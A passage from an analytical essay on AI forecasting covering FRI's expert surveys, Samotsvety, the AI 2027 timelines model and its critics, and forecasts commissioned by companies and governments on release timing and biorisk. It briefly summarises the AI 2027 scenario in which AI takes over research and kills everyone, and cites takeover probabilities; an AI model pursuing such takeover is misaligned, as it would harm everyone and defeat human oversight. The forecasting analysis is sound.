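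In the same survey, experts made forecasts about the AI industry that were closer to existing trends. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108. Experts also expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top technology companies, half their share in 2023.

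In the first wave, the median expert forecast was that AI would score 75% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected a score of 90% or more by then. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, which suggests that it could already pass 75% on the easier ones, about four years ahead of the experts' date.

The forecasts for Wave 8's question about METR's time horizon became outdated even faster. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. A few panelists may have answered after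 seeing the result.

FRI also asked when a model would first manage tasks of eight hours or more at the same success rate. The answers are hard to square with the panel's own forecasts for 2026. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about 8.4 months means doubling every

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 7.1 months

At that pace, the time horizon would take another 8.8 months to reach eight hours, which would be in September 2027. The same calculation for each group gives:

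| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

All three groups expected progress to slow after 2026, and the public expected a very large slowdown. They may have had good reason, because METR was already short of long tasks, and a model can't be recorded as reaching eight hours if nobody can measure it. But people also tend to underestimate exponential growth, and the superforecasters, who have the most practice with numbers like these, gave the date closest to the trend.

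### The Millennium Prize forecasts and the Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, in LEAP's second wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the six unsolved problems on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list. The institute had offered prizes for seven famous mathematical problems in 2000, and mathematicians had since solved only one. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

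Some of the experts who gave low probabilities relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

This gives a reference point for the panel's forecasts, counting from September 2025 to the end of each year:

| Deadline | Experts' median, with AI's help | Base rate, with or without AI |
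|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

The medians for 2027 and 2030 are about what a forecaster would give if they expected mathematics to continue at its old pace, with AI contributing to almost every solution. That pace is hard to estimate from only one solved problem. The panel expected AI to speed up mathematics noticeably only in the 2030s.

The experts disagreed most about whether existing kinds of AI could produce new mathematical ideas. Those who gave high probabilities cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising FrontierMath scores. They also cited Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which turned out to be the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The sceptics replied that Olympiad problems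 can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy mathematicians for their whole careers. They added that AI could still solve fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and several thought AI would need an entirely new design.

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the best known of the seven problems. It came 14 months after the survey closed. If FRI decides that AI's contribution was large enough, the median forecasts will have these Brier scores on the simple scale:

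by 2027: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

by 2030: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

by 2040: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

The rules could still affect the first of these. Some panelists noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize. If the question required a prize, it could not resolve yes for 2027 but still could for 2030. Panelists also read "substantially assist" in different ways. One understood it to require a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI, which is a higher standard than speeding up their work.

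All three scores come from a single event, so it would be unfair to judge the panel on them alone. But its forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath and METR's time horizon were also too low. Although those results are not independent, they make bad luck a less convincing explanation.

The Riemann result may be more useful for comparing the panelists with one another. Such comparisons were difficult in the 2022 tournament because participants' short-run forecasts were similar. On the Millennium question, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. If the question resolves yes, the first group will have given the correct outcome at least five times the probability that the second group did. FRI plans to check whether its most accurate panelists also differ from the others in their views of the more distant future, and it already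 has their forecasts for AGI and catastrophe.

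## Forecasting teams that built their own AI timelines

FRI asks hundreds of panelists the same questions. A few forecasters with excellent records have instead focused on when advanced AI will arrive and published their own dates. Eli Lifland did this with the forecasting team Samotsvety and later with the AI Futures Project, whose dates come partly from a computer model.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

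Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere started Samotsvety as a team on Foretell, the forerunner of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They then invited others with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open. Lifland ranked first on the RAND programme, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). In the comments on *Samotsvety’s AI risk forecasts*, a reader estimated that Lifland was about as accurate on Metaculus as the Community Prediction, although he was trying to answer as many questions as possible. Samotsvety (2023) acknowledges that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months.

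In September 2022 the group published forecasts about AI, partly because the FTX Foundation had requested them. Samotsvety (2022) lists 11 forecasters, though 13 is also cited. Lifland calculated separate results for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

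| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The first two rows assume that no other catastrophe happens first.

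Lifland combined the answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Both steps affect the result when people disagree this much. If three people say 3%, 25% and 91.5%, their plain average is 40%, the geometric mean of their odds gives 32%, and dropping the extremes leaves 25%. For the group of five, only three answers to each question remained, so the difference between 25% and 14% could easily come from one or two people.

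Samotsvety's figures were far above those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because an AI takeover need not kill that many people. But in a survey after the tournament, which used almost the same definition of AGI as Samotsvety, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Samotsvety gave 32% by 2042. When told to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1%, while Samotsvety put existential catastrophe, a broader category, at 38%.

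Some of the difference probably comes from who joined. The founders recruited a few members through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the group towards effective altruism. Most members had also read or skimmed Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and they discussed it section by section over several weeks. Reading the report can't fully explain the difference, because Good Judgment's superforecasters also studied Carlsmith's argument and put the risk at only 1%. Samotsvety published no reasoning with its 2022 figures, so it is hard to tell which arguments its members found convincing.

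Eight members forecast AGI again in January 2023. They defined it as AI that could pass a Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts, with judges trying to expose the machine. Because a system might become economically powerful long before it could pass such a test, the group told members to follow the spirit of the definition. On average they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which each member gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. The method of combining forecasts made little difference this time, since the plain average and the geometric mean of the odds differed by at most one percentage point.

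Samotsvety's AGI forecast rose from 32% by late 2042 to roughly 50% by 2041, though the group described its earlier forecasts as only "a bit lower". The new definition may explain part of the change. Members had also spent more time using the latest AI systems, and had started thinking through AI progress year by year and relying less on general base rates. They thought AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan.

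### From Samotsvety to *AI 2027*

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the Good Judgment Project for AI Impacts, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next few years of AI. OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in a public dispute in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, with Lifland on the team. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the date on the 2021 story might take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. His assessment is much looser evidence than a tournament score, and he was not neutral, since he helped write the sequel.

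The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI takes over the programming at a leading American company early in 2027, then the research, and becomes superintelligent within the year. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. The other ending is more hopeful. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again.

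Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) as the date the team expected. In a note added that November, the team explained that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because there is a limit to how early AGI can arrive but almost none to how late. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still give it only a modest probability. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

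The forecasting company FutureSearch helped to write the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*. Its forecasters included Tolga Bilge, who had also forecast with Samotsvety. They expected everything to happen later than in the story. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) argue in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* that real experiments can take months however fast the programmers are, and that AI companies may prefer selling to consumers over automating their own research. They also thought a slower timeline would give governments longer to step in, and suspected that early government action, which *AI 2027* mostly left out, might matter more than anything else.

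### How the model reaches a date

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The simpler version of the model extends the trend in METR's time horizon. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would keep the same pace, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that they would slow down. In the model, the superhuman coder arrives a few months after the time horizon is long enough, to allow time for the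 AI to become fast and cheap. Lifland thought the horizon had to reach ten years of human work on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half was enough.

Lifland put more weight on a second version, which starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems in AI Digest's survey. It takes the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench and adds time for whatever real work requires beyond that. These are the forecasters' central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

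| What AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
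| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Most of these numbers are educated guesses. To get the figure for vague instructions, Lifland guessed three ranges, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right.

Finally, the model lets AI speed up its own development. It treats better algorithms as half of AI progress and more computing power as the other half, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. On Lifland's central figures, algorithms improve about 1.17 times as fast as in 2024 when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. If f is the share of the 42.5 months already covered, the speed of algorithmic progress in between is

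m = 1 + 0.17 × (7.5 / 0.17)^f

and the speed of AI progress as a whole is (1 + m)/2, which rises from about 1.09 to 4.75. Adding up the time needed at each stage gives

∫₀¹ 42.5 / [(1 + m)/2] df ≈ 26 months

If AI matches the best human on RE-Bench in mid-2026, the superhuman coder would arrive at the end of 2029 without any speed-up, or around July 2028 with it. The July 2028 date is just over a month earlier than it would otherwise be, because companies have better models internally than they release.

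The real model repeats this calculation thousands of times with values drawn from wide ranges. Its median for Lifland was December 2028, later than in this single run, partly because a very long delay in any step pushes the total up. Each forecaster then adjusted for things outside the model, such as wars and recessions. Their final medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. All three are later than March 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the story.

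### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published the most detailed criticism of the model. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

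t = T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

However large n becomes, t never exceeds T/α, which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. On this curve, AI can therefore do tasks of infinite length in less than four years, regardless of its starting time horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

The model used exactly 10% in every run, though its results depend heavily on that figure. At 5% the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% after 30 months. The past data don't show which figure is right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data almost equally well. For 2030, one curve predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

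titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. And the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. They had typed in their own ranges for when AI would match the best human, which in Lifland's case ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because a table did list the ranges, but still considered it misleading.

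A widely shared graph showed the time horizon rising steeply in line with *AI 2027*, and Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted new AI models on it as weak evidence for the forecast. But the simulation had not produced that curve, so new AI models falling on it were no evidence that the simulation worked. The caption also said each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%.

The objection about infinity is weaker against the version Lifland preferred, because the time horizon accounts for only 18 of his 42.5 months. titotal replies that this version mostly adds more guesses to the same calculation, and that extra parts make a model worse unless evidence supports them. The table of gaps supports that complaint, because FutureSearch's total was more than twice as long as Jurkovic's for the same list of obstacles.

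### The authors' reply

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replied late in 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The worst was a programming error that made AI speed up research too early. In one example, algorithmic progress halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times the 2024 speed, but the code made it 3.06 times. Fixing this error alone moved the median about nine months later. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

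They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is possible. They also argued that long tasks depend mainly on planning and noticing mistakes, and that an AI able to do this over a thousand years of work could probably do it over two thousand. titotal had argued nearly the opposite about shorter tasks, saying that an amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience, and AI has fewer examples of such projects to learn from.

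The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends or how sharply, and the forecast date depends on both. After the team fixed the programming error, the accelerating curve fit past data much better and the steady one fit worse. The team admits this was luck, because nobody had compared the model with past data before publishing it.

Their broader defence is that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is assuming something about what lawyers will be doing in ten years, even without putting a number on it. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. That is reasonable if readers treat the model as a rough aid, but precise dates and professional-looking graphs can make guesses seem better founded than they are.

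### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

The team released a new model on 31 December 2025. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower standard than the superhuman coder. Progress in the new model depends on computing power and better algorithms instead of simply on time.

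Newspapers reported the new dates as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon", 2026), a Romanian report based on one in *The Guardian*, gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo said that the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out and were now a little later still. According to Longterm Wiki, the team also changed its website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's, to reduce the confusion.

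The dates soon moved the other way. These are the medians the authors have published, although the milestone changes:

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | December 2028 | | |
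| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | all co-authors 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new doubling time is based on data, but the shorter requirement is a personal judgment that nobody can check until an automated coder exists.

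In August the team added a method that relies less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought uplift minus one was doubling every five months, with an automated coder corresponding to an uplift of 20. The time remaining was therefore

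5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] = 21 months

which leads to May 2028. This curve never reaches infinity, but the present value of uplift is very uncertain. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought those numbers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees had estimated 4 on average. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

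The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue growth. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and the time horizon all led to nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team accepts that it may have unconsciously picked values that suited its existing views. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers. One asked why a large speed-up should mean that AI could manage alone, since a tool that makes programmers many times faster may still be useless without them. The team replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift shows how much of it is left.

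The same reader who listed the August dates found it odd that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task was November 2028, a month before his median for a superhuman AI researcher. An AI of the first kind should already be able to do AI research.

### How closely events have followed the story

*AI 2027* contains many specific predictions, so the AI Futures Project can compare the story's pace with actual events. In February 2026 it estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. It raised the estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

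The result depends on how the team averages. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the team had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, which may explain part of the rise. Some events in the story have not happened. China has apparently not merged its AI projects under state control, and public concern about AI has barely changed in the survey the team uses to track it.

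A METR report in November then changed the authors' minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the story had reached five months later. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be much smaller. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire the human ones than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made mistakes.

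Others were less confident, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He also thought people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because METR had mostly confirmed what the companies were already saying. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI to show that it handled much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. The length of tasks it handled at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

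METR and Naam could both be right, because METR studied Anthropic, and Naam says Anthropic has not published comparable data. AI might also speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. But Naam's evidence is directly relevant to the step from benchmarks to real work, for which the 2025 model had relied on guesses.

### What a tournament record adds

Lifland's record shows that he is very good at estimating probabilities for events a few months away. It doesn't show whether he can predict which curve the time horizon will follow over several years, because no tournament has tested that. Forecasters with good records also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median three years later than Lifland's, and members of Samotsvety had earlier differed by 26 years.

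In 2022 Lifland gave the most weight to people with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. He ranked Samotsvety's combined forecast second and the superforecasters' third, and admitted that he was biased in favour of his own team. He gave Metaculus little weight because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

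A forecaster's experience may help most in deciding how far to trust a model. In April 2025 Lifland's model gave a date of December 2028, but he published 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. In May, corrections to such mistakes moved the same version's date to March 2030. In August 2026 he was still glad he had made the adjustment. By November, however, he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If he is right, the model's original date was more accurate than the one he published.

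Forecasters should move their dates when the evidence changes, so the authors' revisions are not in themselves a sign of poor forecasting. Metaculus's AGI date also moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. But Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier in roughly three months, which shows how weakly the earlier evidence had constrained it. By comparison, the experts on FRI's panel gave 2050 as their median for AGI, if it arrives this century. The width of these authors' ranges is probably more informative than their latest medians. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

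The forecast for 2027 comes due soon but may be difficult to score. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would rather lose its human researchers or its AI, and the company may never have to choose. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it, the result at the end of 2027 won't show whether the model was right.

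## Forecasts commissioned by AI companies and governments

Some AI companies and governments have hired forecasters to help them make decisions, such as how to release a model. Published accounts of this work usually describe the questions and sometimes the answers, but rarely what the client did differently afterwards.

### OpenAI and the release of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch would push competitors to move faster and take less care, which it called "acceleration risk". According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the release's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect measurable signs of acceleration.

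The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and having a quieter launch than GPT-3's would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not say how many forecasters it had asked or how large they expected these effects to be.

There is no sign that their answers changed the release. OpenAI said that worry about acceleration was one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the launch. But the forecasters were considering a further six months, which OpenAI does not appear to have taken. OpenAI also argued that recent launches had shown the limits of a quiet launch, especially when a model has new abilities that are easy to use. That is a reasonable objection to relying on a quiet launch, but it is not an argument against a delay.

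Strictly speaking, the forecasters gave predictions and not advice. Someone could believe that a delay would slow the competition and still favour releasing the model, because a delay has costs too. The prediction that mattered most is also impossible to check. It was the difference between two quantities:

effect of waiting = expected acceleration if OpenAI waits − expected acceleration if it does not

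OpenAI could follow only one plan, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other. The company called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

### Dates for dangerous abilities

Google DeepMind commissioned forecasts that are easier to check. For its 2024 paper on tests of dangerous capabilities, forecasters from the Swift Centre predicted when AI models would pass the tests. A company can use such dates to estimate how long it has to prepare safeguards, and anyone can score the forecasts once a model passes. It is unclear whether the forecasts affected DeepMind's own plans.

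The European Union now asks leading AI companies for similar estimates. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the code to define levels of risk and describe the safeguards each level would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainty.

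This ties forecasts to decisions more closely than OpenAI's exercise did, because a company that expects to reach the next level in six months has already written down what it will need by then. But the companies make the estimates themselves, and the rule does not require them to report how earlier estimates turned out. The independent experts who led the drafting were also concerned that nobody at the EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' plans, had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a unit for this. Without one, the office may struggle to tell whether a company made its estimate carefully or chose one that suited it.

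### AI and the risk of an epidemic

Forecasters can also estimate how well a safeguard would work before anyone adopts it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues did this for FRI in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if AI gained certain abilities.

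One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Another was enabling half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The experts' median estimates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

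| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. If the risk stays the same each year, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3% over ten years, and a yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to about 14%.

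The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The experts expected these to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the study, adds that the safeguards on AI included keeping the most advanced models' weights private. This matters because people who can download a model can also remove its protections.

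The experts estimated a higher risk if AI does well on a test than if it enables half of all non-experts to make a virus, even though the second should be more alarming. They may have taken the test result as a sign of many other abilities. They may also have been unable to distinguish very precisely between such small probabilities, which would make the 90% figure less reliable too.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' own numbers show how unlikely they had considered this. If c is the chance they gave AI of reaching this level by early 2026, the date the question assumed, and r is the risk if it did not, then consistency requires

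0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Since r cannot be below zero, c cannot be more than 20%. If r was 0.2%, c was only about 8%. (These figures are approximate, because they come from group medians.)

A later survey gives reason to doubt the study, which, taken literally, implied that the risk was now 1.5% and that governments and companies should act on that figure.

### A test in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to see whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use AI models, some with their biosecurity protections removed.

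Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
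| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

That is about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But the effect the forecasters expected would have produced about 20 successes in the AI group. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The virologists may have done worst because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

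The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' starting figure in the earlier study, even though AI had since passed the virology test that those experts expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The participants were different, and the new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Even so, the earlier experts seem to have overestimated how worried people would be once AI had passed the test. Other forecasts of how people will react to an event that has not happened yet may also overestimate the reaction.

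After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who gave a second forecast lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. A small change makes sense, since beginners using AI are only one possible cause of an outbreak. The forecasters said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. But they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

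Those forecasts may be too low, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and AI has improved a lot since. The two studies also show why it is difficult to base policy on a test score. AI did better on the virology test than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in the laboratory less than forecasters expected. FRI's accounts of the studies name no company or government that changed a policy in response.

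### Forecasting for the US government

In a review of its crowd forecasting programme, RAND (2024) described a government client that wanted forecasts about several security risks, including China's AI technology. RAND also hired six of its best forecasters to work directly with its analysts.

A RAND team used the crowd to study whether China could build advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips. The United States restricts exports of chip technology to China partly to stay ahead in AI, so it needs to know how soon China could manage without foreign machines. A team member said the results would "help inform" proposals for US policy, but RAND named no decision that had changed.

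RAND later compared the crowd's forecasts with those of an expert workshop. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to Think Tank Weekly (2026). Only the forecasts for 2026 could have been scored, because the others were for 2030. The comparison also covers just one question about one technology, which is little basis for choosing between the methods.

RAND also collected 183,752 written explanations from forecasters before it closed the programme. A client who wants to know why forecasters give an event a 20% chance may find these more useful than the number.

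Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed officials about why US intelligence agencies did not adopt crowd forecasting. They found three main obstacles: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts could be. More evidence of accuracy could remove only the last obstacle.

The questions may have been part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over questions that were relevant to policy. That was reasonable for research on accuracy, but an official deciding on export controls needs to know what the controls will achieve, and forecasts of that are much harder to score. The federation recommended that a government-funded research centre develop a new programme, and suggested RAND's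 as one candidate.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a more modest proposal from RAND, presents forecasting as an addition to the methods that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Analysts would probably resist this less than a rival source of forecasts.

### British forecasting inside government

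Britain has relied more on its own officials. In April 2020 it launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting site for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) lists a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the extent of Arctic sea ice as typical subjects. By February 2023 the site had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), the American programme that RAND later took over.

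That month the two programmes agreed to ask the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. They wanted to see where people inside and outside government disagreed, and whether one group noticed developments before the other. Neither programme named a decision that depended on the answers.

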